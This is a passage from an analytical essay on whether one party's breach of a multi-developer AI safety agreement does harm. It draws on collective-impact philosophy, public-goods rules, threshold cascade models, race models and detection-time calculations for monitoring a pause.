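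*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a reply to arguments like Budolfson's, examines how many people would have to change their behaviour to get through the buffer. If everyone willing to cooperate couldn't get through it together, the group has no more reason to try than an individual does. An agreement among the five AI developers passes this test if compliance by all five would prevent the harm, even if E's compliance alone wouldn't.

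A compute cap can be designed with a large buffer. If C trained a model at twice the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the model would use only about half as much computing power as DeepSeek-R1, which is already available, so the breach would probably do almost no direct harm. But the buffer shrinks as methods improve, so a breach of the same size might be safe in 2027 but not in 2030.

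### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky agrees with Budolfson that an individual's chance of making a difference can be tiny, and thinks it is sometimes zero. But Nefsky (2016) argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. Many people who vote in a large election think their vote helps to elect their candidate, though they don't expect it to decide the result, and Nefsky believes they are getting something right.

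She doesn't count every causal contribution as help. If a driver adds coins to a parking meter that already covers her until six, when parking becomes free, and an officer later sees time on the meter and doesn't ticket her, the extra coins were part of the cause but were superfluous. An act can help only if it's possible that the good result will fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, adds that it must also be possible for the result to happen partly because enough people do.

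By this test, E's compliance seems to help even under the 10 percent threshold, where E's choice alone never decides the outcome. The harm may still happen because too few developers comply, or be avoided because enough do. So E would have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on its choice being decisive.

Fanciullo's objection is a problem for this conclusion. He replaces the other 9,999 people in Parfit's desert with one machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding a single pint seems pointless in both cases, but Nefsky's conditions appear to be met. She could answer that a machine doesn't act, so nobody is failing to act in the required way. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines with one pint each, and asks why it should matter whether people or machines pour the water. E is in much the same position as the person beside the machine, because the four larger developers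 decide whether the harm happens.

Asker argues that Nefsky's account also fails the standards Nefsky applies to rival accounts. One standard is that a small gain in pleasure or convenience must not easily outweigh the reason to act. A developer may expect to gain billions from a breach, so a reason that convenience can easily outweigh won't restrain it much.

Nefsky thinks the duty to help is imperfect, so people must do their part often enough rather than on every occasion. Someone who cares about the climate should fly and drive less, but no particular Sunday drive has to be wrong. A duty like that might suit an agreement to slow AI progress over several years, where a developer that overshoots in March can hold back in April. It doesn't suit a limit on each model if one model could cause a catastrophe, because training the next model safely wouldn't make up for the catastrophe. Nefsky's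 account may give E a reason to comply, but it doesn't make the direct harm of E's breach any larger.

### Total effort and the weakest contributor

Economists face a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contribute. They had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each member provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, just as a convoy that stays together can travel no faster than its slowest ship. Under a best-shot rule, the largest contribution alone determines the amount. For example, if one AI developer publishes a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in models, the others can use it even if their own research failed.

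Suppose we score each developer's restraint from 0 to 10, and all five start at 9. Then C's score drops to 2. The sum falls from 45 to 38, a loss of about 16 percent, while the minimum falls from 9 to 2. If B's score then drops to 2 as well, the sum falls by another 7, but the minimum doesn't change. So the two breaches do equal damage if safety depends on the total, but if it depends on the weakest contributor, the first breach does most or all of the damage, and a company that breaches second can truthfully say that it added little.

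Which rule applies depends on the danger the parties fear. If they fear what anyone could do with the most capable model in existence, restraint is a weakest-link good, because one unrestrained developer is enough to build that model. Safety testing is also a weakest-link good, for the same reason that it resembles the law against assault. But if the parties worry about how fast the whole field moves, restraint is probably better described as a total-effort good.

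Size also matters less under a weakest-link rule. E has a seventh of A's computing power, so a run that takes A one month would take E about seven months if their chips are equally good. But once E has finished, its model is as dangerous as A's would have been. Ranking the five developers by their share of computing power would make E a minor concern. That ranking reflects E's effect on the pace of the field, but it understates E's effect on how dangerous the most dangerous model is.

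In laboratory games, a weakest-link rule encourages people to contribute, even though any one party can ruin the outcome for everyone. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had players contribute one after another and found that free riding was lowest when only the smallest contribution counted and highest when only the largest did. A player who contributes less under the weakest-link rule reduces his own benefit too. The result is less reassuring for AI agreements, because a developer that breaches may gain a lead over its rivals as well as sharing everyone's loss.

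### Several separate risks

A breach can also create a danger that doesn't depend on whether other parties comply. Suppose each unrestrained developer independently carries a 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. The first breach then raises the risk from zero to 2 percent. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, that breach alone adds 200,000 expected deaths.

If all five breach, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4 percent, so the total risk is 9.6 percent. That is slightly less than five times 2 percent because two developers might both cause a catastrophe, which the calculation counts once. Kagan notes in passing that in cases like this the number of other people acting is irrelevant, because each person runs his own risk of triggering the harm.

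On these numbers, a developer can't easily excuse its breach by pointing to its rivals. With four already unrestrained, the fifth still adds about 1.8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, more than nine tenths of what the first added. The comparison with a lawn whose grass is already gone would be badly wrong here. It fits much better if each developer carries a 50 percent risk, because four breaches then leave only a 6 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the fifth can add only about 3 points. So to use this excuse, a developer would have to believe that its rivals have already made catastrophe very likely. It would be odd to believe that and still carry on with its own run as usual.

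The risks may well not be independent. AI developers hire each other's staff and use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could turn up in all five models. If all five models would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk stays at 2 percent however many developers breach. The actual total would probably be between 2 and 9.6 percent. The first breach adds 2 percentage points whether or not the risks are independent.

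### The unilateralist's curse

If one breach can do serious harm, the chance that at least one party will breach matters. Suppose each of the five parties has an independent 10 percent chance of breaching. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so the chance of at least one breach is 41 percent. With ten such parties, it would be 65 percent. Adding developers brings more of the world's computing power under the agreement, but it also makes it less likely that every party will comply.

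None of the five needs to be greedy or dishonest. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members care only about the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each member acts on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best. The member who goes ahead is likely to be the one who most underestimated the harm, and the accurate judgements of all the others don't prevent that member from acting. Schubert (2022) gives as examples the release of rabbits in Australia, leaks of information about weapons, and the possibility that one country might try to cool the climate by itself.

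Suppose the five developers each assess an unsafe training run, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any developer may proceed on its own judgment, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. If three of the five must agree first, the chance falls to just under 1 percent. Requiring all five to agree would reduce it further, but would also let a single mistaken developer block a safe run. These figures again depend on the developers making mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty test, voting helps much less.

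Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to discourage members from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this when they consider testing the principle on past cases. People who act against the judgement of their peers are sometimes right, and a rule that held all of them back would stop those people too. But the argument for conformity is stronger when the parties have already agreed on a limit, because they have had the chance to discuss their disagreements. A developer that then breaches because it thinks its own run is safe should at least ask why the other four didn't think so.

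Suppose that each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of breaching the agreement and, if it does, a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one breach is then 41 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 percent, compared with 9.6 percent if all five were unrestrained. The agreement therefore removes nearly nine tenths of the risk. If a single breach were enough to defeat its purpose, it would instead fail 41 percent of the time. The 1 percent figure also holds only if the other four developers are as likely to comply after the first breach as they were before it.

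## How one breach changes the other parties' incentives

If C trains its oversized model, A, B, D and E each have to decide whether complying is still worth it. That depends on why they were complying. If D tests its models because its insurer insists on it, C's breach gives D no reason to stop testing. But if D was forgoing a bigger training run only because C was doing the same, D no longer has that reason to hold back, and A, B and E may be reasoning the same way.

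### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

With only A and B, each can race or hold back, so there are four possible outcomes. The table ranks them for A in two games, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). B ranks its own outcomes in the same way.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| A races while B holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A holds back while B races | 1 | 1 |

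In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with their third-best outcome, although both would prefer to hold back together. The assurance game swaps each party's top two outcomes, so each most wants both to hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. Game theorists also call this the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither party gains by changing its choice alone.

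If B races, A's best choice in the assurance game switches from holding back to racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing was already A's best choice, so if A was holding back, something outside the payoff table must have been stopping it. A may have feared a heavy fine. B's breach doesn't reduce that fine, but A may start to doubt that anyone will collect it. Or A may have complied so that B would keep complying. In that case B's breach removes A's motive, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma works much like an assurance game.

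Some developers might hold back regardless of what their rivals do, for example because they think their own next model would be a disaster. So a breach unravels an agreement only to the extent that the other parties' compliance depends on enough of their rivals complying.

Researchers disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing language models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the international AI race as a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that each country wants to maximise its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that assumption, a country that slows down while its rival races must lose, because safety isn't part of what it is trying to maximise. The paper justifies this by arguing that defeat by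 a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a more distant one. A government that thought both dangers were close could be in a stag hunt, even with the same technology.

### Schelling's critical number

When an agreement has more than two parties, those still complying after a breach have to decide whether enough of them remain for compliance to be worthwhile. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) shows how to analyse such choices. The title refers to hockey players who thought it was foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. One of them said that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear helmets. In Schelling's basic model, everyone has the same two options, and the value of each option depends only on how many other people choose it.

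To apply this to the five developers, suppose for now that they are identical. Each rival's restraint is worth 3, in arbitrary units, to a developer that complies but only 1 to one that breaches, because a breaching developer's own model keeps it in danger whatever its rivals do. A developer that complies also loses c by holding back. When m of the other four comply, complying is therefore worth 3m − c and breaching is worth m, so complying is better when 2m is greater than c.

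| Others complying (m) | Breaching pays | Complying pays if c = 5 | Complying pays if c = 7 | Complying pays if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −7 | −9 |

When c = 5, the agreement survives one breach but not two. While everyone complies, each developer sees four others complying and gets 7, compared with 4 if it breached. If C breaches, each of the remaining four sees three others complying. Each now gets 4 by complying and would get 3 by breaching, so they all stay. If E breaches as well, each of the remaining three sees two others complying. Each would then get 1 by complying and 2 by breaching, so they all leave and everyone ends up with 0.

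With c = 7, the agreement is stable as long as all five developers comply, because each gets 5 by complying and 4 by breaching. After C's breach, the others get 2 by complying and 3 by breaching, so the agreement collapses. With c = 9, a developer gains by breaching even if all four rivals comply, since it gets 4 instead of 3. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gets 3 if all comply and 0 if all breach. The agreement never holds without enforcement, so it would be misleading to blame its failure on whoever breached first.

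An outsider who sees five developers complying can't tell whether c is 5 or 7, because the agreement looks the same in both cases until one of them breaches.

Schelling's critical number, k, is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by complying together even if everybody else breaches. With c = 5, k is 3, because three compliers get 1 each, compared with 0 if nobody complied. With c = 7, k is 4. With c = 9, k is 5, because four compliers would only break even, so an agreement is worth signing only if it includes everyone.

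A group of size k may still need some way to bind its members. Three compliers at c = 5 get 1 each, but any of them could get 2 by breaching. If they bind themselves, the other two developers each prefer to join, because three rivals are already complying. Once all five are in, the agreement holds without a binding mechanism. So three developers that bind themselves could rebuild this agreement after a collapse. At c = 7 it would take four. Without such a joint move, the collapse is likely to last, because a developer that goes back to complying alone gets −5 or −7. Schelling describes people stuck like this, each waiting for the others to switch.

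When c is 5 or 7, the first developer to breach makes itself worse off even before its rivals react. If all five developers are identical, it must have breached by mistake or because it expected the others to breach. At c = 5, a mistake is easy to repair. C can raise its payoff from 4 back to 7 by returning to compliance, and the others have no reason to leave in the meantime. At c = 7, the others want to leave as soon as they learn of the breach, so C would have to return to compliance before they act.

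These results assume that rivals' restraint is worth more to a developer that complies than to one that breaches. If the reverse is true, breaching becomes more tempting as more developers comply. Schelling's example is whaling, where whalers who limit their catch leave more whales for those who don't. An AI developer that sees its rivals' pause mainly as a chance to take their customers is in the same position as a whaler who doesn't limit his catch. A developer that mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe gains less from its rivals' pause if its own model brings the danger back.

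A breach may even give the others more reason to do their part. Schelling mentions tow cables, which drivers carry in case a car breaks down. Two cars need only one cable between them, so carrying one is most worthwhile when few other drivers do. If five developers share the search for a flaw that all their models might have, and C stops looking, D may look harder. This is plausible for safety research that everyone can use, but much less so for a pause, where C's breach gives D a competitor to catch up with.

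### Granovetter's thresholds

Real developers differ in how much they lose by holding back. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, centres on such differences. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter's main example is a riot, in which some people will break windows alone and others join only when the crowd is large enough to make arrest unlikely.

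A developer's cost c determines its threshold, which is the number of breaches by others it must see before it breaches too. The threshold is 0 for a developer with c = 9, which breaches even if no one else has. It is 1 for c = 7, 2 for c = 5, 3 for c = 3 and 4 for c = 1.

Suppose the costs are 9 for C, 7 for B, 5 for D, 3 for A and 1 for E. C breaches first. That one breach reaches B's threshold, so B follows. D then breaches after two breaches, A after three, and E, the last of the five, after four.

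If B's cost is 5 instead of 7 and nothing else changes, B's threshold rises from 1 to 2. After C breaches, B and D each need to see a second breach before they follow, and A and E need even more, so all four keep complying. A modest difference in B's cost makes the same breach by C nearly harmless instead of ruinous.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people stand in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, and eventually everyone riots. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one broken window. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the crowds differ in only one person's threshold.

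Knowing the average threshold isn't enough to predict the result. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. At most about six people riot until the standard deviation of the thresholds, a measure of their spread, passes about 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly 100. A survey finding that AI companies are, on average, fairly willing to hold back would therefore be little help in predicting whether their agreement could survive a breach.

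Suppose an outsider knows only that each of the five developers is equally likely to have a threshold of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Of the 3,125 possible combinations, 1,024 lead to no breaches because nobody has a threshold of 0. In 1,296, all five developers breach, and in the other 805, the breaches stop after one, two or three developers. After a first breach, the chance that all five end up breaching is about 62 percent, and the chance that nobody else does is about 19 percent. Even an outsider who understood perfectly how cascades work would therefore be very unsure what C's breach will lead to.

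Actual thresholds are difficult to measure. Granovetter points out that they depend on the situation, so a person's threshold for joining a riot can change from one riot to the next. The order in which people acted can be used to estimate their thresholds afterwards, but using those estimates to explain why they acted is circular. Granovetter describes how David Dozier tried to avoid this problem using data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier estimated how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then used the results to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model beat standard methods only when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics could not have been measured beforehand. No comparable set of AI agreements exists to learn from.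 Companies can say what they would do if a rival breached an agreement, but they have reasons to exaggerate.

The size of the party in breach also matters. Granovetter lets some people count for more than others. In one of his examples, a man will riot once half of a crowd of 100 has joined in, and 48 people have done so. If they are all strangers, he holds back. But if 20 people in the crowd are his friends, 15 of them are rioting, and he counts each friend twice, the rioters make up 63 of 120, or 52.5 percent, and he joins.

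Suppose instead that the five developers are weighted by their computing power, scaled so that the average weight is 1. A counts as 1.75, B as 1.25, C as 1, D as 0.75 and E as 0.25. If they all have c = 5 again, each complies as long as the combined weight of the others complying is above 2.5. If E, the smallest, breaches, that weight is still 3 for A and higher for the rest, so nobody leaves. If A, the largest, breaches, it falls to 2 for B and 2.25 for C, so both leave. D and E leave too, and the agreement collapses.

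Computing power isn't always the right measure of how much one party's breach will affect another. If E competes with B for the same customers, B may react strongly to E's breach even if E has little computing power.

### Racing by small steps

Both Schelling and Granovetter treat breaching as an either-or choice, but a developer can also relax its precautions a little at a time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in a race between teams to build the first AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. It chooses its precautions, s, between 0 for none and 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success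 and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, nobody knows any team's capability, and all of them take the same level of precautions, s. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so its expected gain is εse/μ. The team wins with probability 1/n, and the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster if it does, so its expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they take full precautions.

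With five teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, precautions fall to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. At full precautions, a team gains five times as much from a small cut as it loses. As everyone's precautions fall, winning becomes less valuable because the winner is less likely to succeed, and at 0.2 the incentive to cut further disappears. Halving the enmity raises precautions to 0.4, as does doubling the importance of capability (μ = 2).

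Armstrong and colleagues call the gradual decline a ratchet effect. It could be a serious problem for a vaguely worded evaluation commitment, because a company could shorten its tests by a week, see a rival do the same, and shorten them again without anyone committing an obvious breach. But in their model, each team would gain by cutting precautions even if all the others kept theirs in full, just as each developer with c = 9 gains by breaching. The other teams' reason to cut therefore doesn't come from the first cut. The model explains why an unenforced promise might fail, but is less useful for judging whether one particular breach would cause the failure.

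In another version of the model, everyone's capabilities are public, and the leading team's precautions equal its lead over the next team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes precautions of 0.3. If a breach helps the runner-up close the gap to 0.1, the leader's precautions fall to 0.1. A small developer's breach may therefore have little effect on the leader unless that developer is close behind it.

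### Models from 2025 and 2026

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. Whether a state pauses depends on how bad it considers a catastrophe compared with the value of winning safely. Each state has one threshold for pausing if its rival pauses and another for pausing even if its rival races.

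When both states fear catastrophe enough to pause if the other does, but not enough to pause alone, they are in an assurance game, and a breach by either ends the pause. If they fear it less, each prefers to race, so there is no stable pause to undermine. If they fear it enough to pause alone, each keeps pausing even if the other breaches. In an uneven case, the leader prefers to pause even while the laggard races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most attractive when the two states are almost level, and that a smaller prize for winning makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

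In other models, the company that takes the risk bears the danger. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose in each round between safe development, which advances them 1 step, and unsafe development, which advances them 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and a company's unsafe choices add to its own risk of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a game of this kind. If both companies always play safe, each can expect a payoff of 59. If neither ever does, each can expect 68 multiplied by its chance of avoiding ruin, so both are better off developing unsafely unless the risk of ruin is above about 13 percent. These games capture the pressure to keep up with a rival but leave out the danger that a rival's unsafe AI model poses to the company that stayed safe.

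*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to modelling a conditional pledge. In its model, two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

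In one example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, its payoff is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. Two firms that start level get 0.40 each if they both keep pace with safety, compared with 0.345 each if they race. Racing and keeping pace are both stable here, so the example resembles an assurance game. If the risk were much lower, keeping pace together would no longer be stable. If it were somewhat higher, a leader would gain by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never did.

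Fudenberg and Koh then consider a pledge under which both firms pace themselves until either one departs from the plan, after which both race forever. For firms that start level with safety, the pledge works exactly when both prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing at every stage. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the risk never gets so high that a firm would rather slow down while its rival races, since otherwise the threat to race wouldn't be believable.

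This pledge is designed so that any breach ends the whole agreement, which is why no breach happens in the model. But the main version of the model assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable the other is. The pledge would be dangerous in practice because real companies would have to interpret incomplete evidence, and one false alarm could start a permanent race that neither wanted. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so the model doesn't allow for a firm using a pause to do more of it.

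Fudenberg and Koh conclude that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, while Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when nobody knew anyone's capabilities. The results differ mostly because of what the parties can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a possible reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a departure from restraint and respond to it. Their assumption seems more realistic for a continuing agreement in which parties watch each other.

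Many of these models have only two parties. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes two identical players and lists as a limitation that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. In a two-party agreement, one breach leaves only one party complying, so these models can't show whether the remaining parties to a larger agreement would continue it or abandon it.

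With five parties, a conditional pledge to abandon the agreement after any breach may be hard to believe. In the case where C's cost is 9, B's and D's are 5, A's is 3 and E's is 1, C gains 1 by breaching alone. If the other four had made this pledge and C believed them, C would expect its payoff to fall from 3 to 0 after a breach, so it would comply. But after C's breach, each of the other four still does better by complying. To carry out its threat, B would have to give up an agreement that still benefits it. If B's cost were 7, its threat would be believable, because it would want to leave anyway. The parties that value the agreement most are the least likely to abandon it after a breach, which makes the agreement more resilient but also makes it safer for C to exploit them.

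## Detection, response time and the reward for breaching

A threat to abandon an agreement only restrains C if the others would learn of C's breach in time to respond. Suppose C needs eight months to train its oversized model, and the other four developers need two months to organise an effective response, such as persuading chip suppliers to cut C off. If C announces the run on its first day, the response takes effect six months before training ends. If C hides the run and the others discover it seven months in, their response takes effect a month after C has finished.

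The others can still punish C after the model exists, so C will weigh the punishment it expects against what it gains before anyone notices.

### How soon the others must find out

Suppose C gains g a month for the D months its breach goes undetected. The others then respond, and from then on C loses L a month compared with complying. C values each month only d times as much as the month before, where d is between 0 and 1.

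Added up, C's gains are worth g(1 − d^D)/(1 − d) today, and its losses are worth L × d^D/(1 − d). Breaching doesn't pay if the losses are at least as large as the gains, which simplifies to:

d^D ≥ g/(g + L)

If g = 1, L = 3 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.25. Since 0.9^13 is about 0.254 and 0.9^14 is about 0.229, detection deters C only if it comes within 13 months. If the breach is twice as profitable (g = 2), the right-hand side rises to 0.4, and the others have only about eight months to detect it.

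The result depends heavily on C's patience. With d = 0.99, the others could take more than eleven years to notice and C still wouldn't gain by breaching. A monthly factor of 0.9 is very low by ordinary business standards, but an AI developer might discount the future that heavily if it believes the next two years will decide who leads the industry. A developer that expects the agreement to collapse soon whatever it does also has more reason to breach, because it has little future cooperation to lose.

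The time inspectors take to detect a breach varies. If they have the same chance of detecting it every month, that chance has to be at least g(1 − d)/(dL) to deter C. With the first set of numbers this is 3.7 percent, so detection would take 27 months on average. This average can be longer than the 13 months above and still deter C because inspectors might detect the breach early, when the punishment would hurt C most.

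All of this assumes that the others can still impose the loss L once they detect the breach. If C's secret year of training has put it so far ahead that nobody can cut it off, catch up with it or take away its customers, C never suffers L. However patient C is, the others then need to detect the breach before C gains that lead.

### A model of a pause between two countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how much time two countries have to respond during a pause, and whether they would pay for enough monitoring to use that time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took the idea from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. The model has a generic leader and a follower six months behind.

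The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up ideas from the leader. At first, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own, slower research, so it takes 12 months to make up a six-month lead. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

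During the pause, both countries stop making their models more capable but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating 24 months into the pause can therefore do its own research four times as fast as it could have at the start. It then catches up in 5.74 months, although the leader is as far ahead as it was when the pause began.

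A rule that inspectors must detect any breach within a year would be adequate at the start of such a pause, but not a year into it. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so inspectors who detect the breach after ten months would meet the standard but still be too late.

Gan then asks when each country would choose to comply. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time, the country that advances gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Gan derives them from assumed values for survival and strategic control, and from an assumed chance of catastrophe of 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do.

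If inspectors catch the cheat in time, which happens with probability p, its rival starts racing too and both get 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), so p must be at least 32 percent. With a catch-up time of 12 months, inspectors must take no more than 31 months on average to find an ongoing breach. By month 24 they have less than half as long to catch the cheat, so they must find breaches about twice as fast.

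Better inspections cost more. In Gan's example, each country would pay 27 times the average number of findings per month, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing. They will therefore pay for at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. That rate deters cheating only if the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, and the catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9.

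| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from pausing after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing pays 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections that keep the pause honest.

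In the model, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating because it makes cheating a bad bet, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's price would cost more than three times what the countries gain from cooperating. A government that fears its rival may be reckless or may miscalculate would want more protection than it should buy according to this model.

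### What changes how long the pause lasts

Gan varies the assumptions and reports the last month in which the two countries could still support the pause.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | 10.9 |
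| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

Matched safety research makes a pause safer, cutting the risk of catastrophe by about a third in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating slightly less tempting and inspections slightly more worthwhile, so a catch-up time of 5.44 months is enough. An evaluation commitment or a shared research programme could help sustain a pause, provided that inspectors can check it too.

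Equal computing power has the opposite effect, because a follower with as many chips as the leader can do fast research of its own instead of depending on copying. Even if it starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the price of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but Gan's formula implies that the agreement would last only about five months. This is discouraging for companies of similar size, and more so for countries that hope to reach an agreement after the follower has caught up in chips.

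These dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Racing remains an equilibrium even when the two countries can afford enough monitoring, so good inspections make a pause possible but don't guarantee one.

In the model, being overtaken even temporarily also counts as a strategic defeat. In its main example, the follower cheats while the leader waits out the full 36 months. The leader loses its lead for a while but is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If reaching that milestone first is all that matters, the follower would gain little from this breach.

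A greater risk of catastrophe doesn't always help sustain a pause either. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those from the simulation, where racing from the start carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing. Its threat to race is therefore empty, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, the risk of racing falls enough to make the threat credible, but the pause can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Fudenberg and Koh excluded this possibility from their model by assuming that the risk never gets so high.

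Gan's finding that response time shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. In every variation where the countries have any time to respond at first, they have less by month 24. The obvious remedy would be to stop chips from accumulating, but Gan's model doesn't include this option because computing power grows whatever the countries do. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include caps on chip production.

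### False alarms

Inspectors in Gan's model never accuse an innocent country, but real monitoring is less reliable. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

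Suppose the five developers abandon their agreement forever after any apparent breach, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pledge, and monitoring has a 0.4 percent chance each month of wrongly flagging each developer. Over a 36-month pause, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 51 percent, so the agreement would more likely than not collapse even if all five complied throughout.

Economists studied this problem in cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to produce less so that prices stay high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes an earlier strategy of James Friedman's, in which companies that see the price drop suspect cheating and compete from then on. If the companies are patient enough, nobody cheats, so the punishment never happens. Friedman assumes that companies know what the price should be if everyone complies.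 In Green and Porter's model, demand sometimes falls on its own, so a company that sees the price drop can't tell whether a rival has overproduced or customers are buying less.

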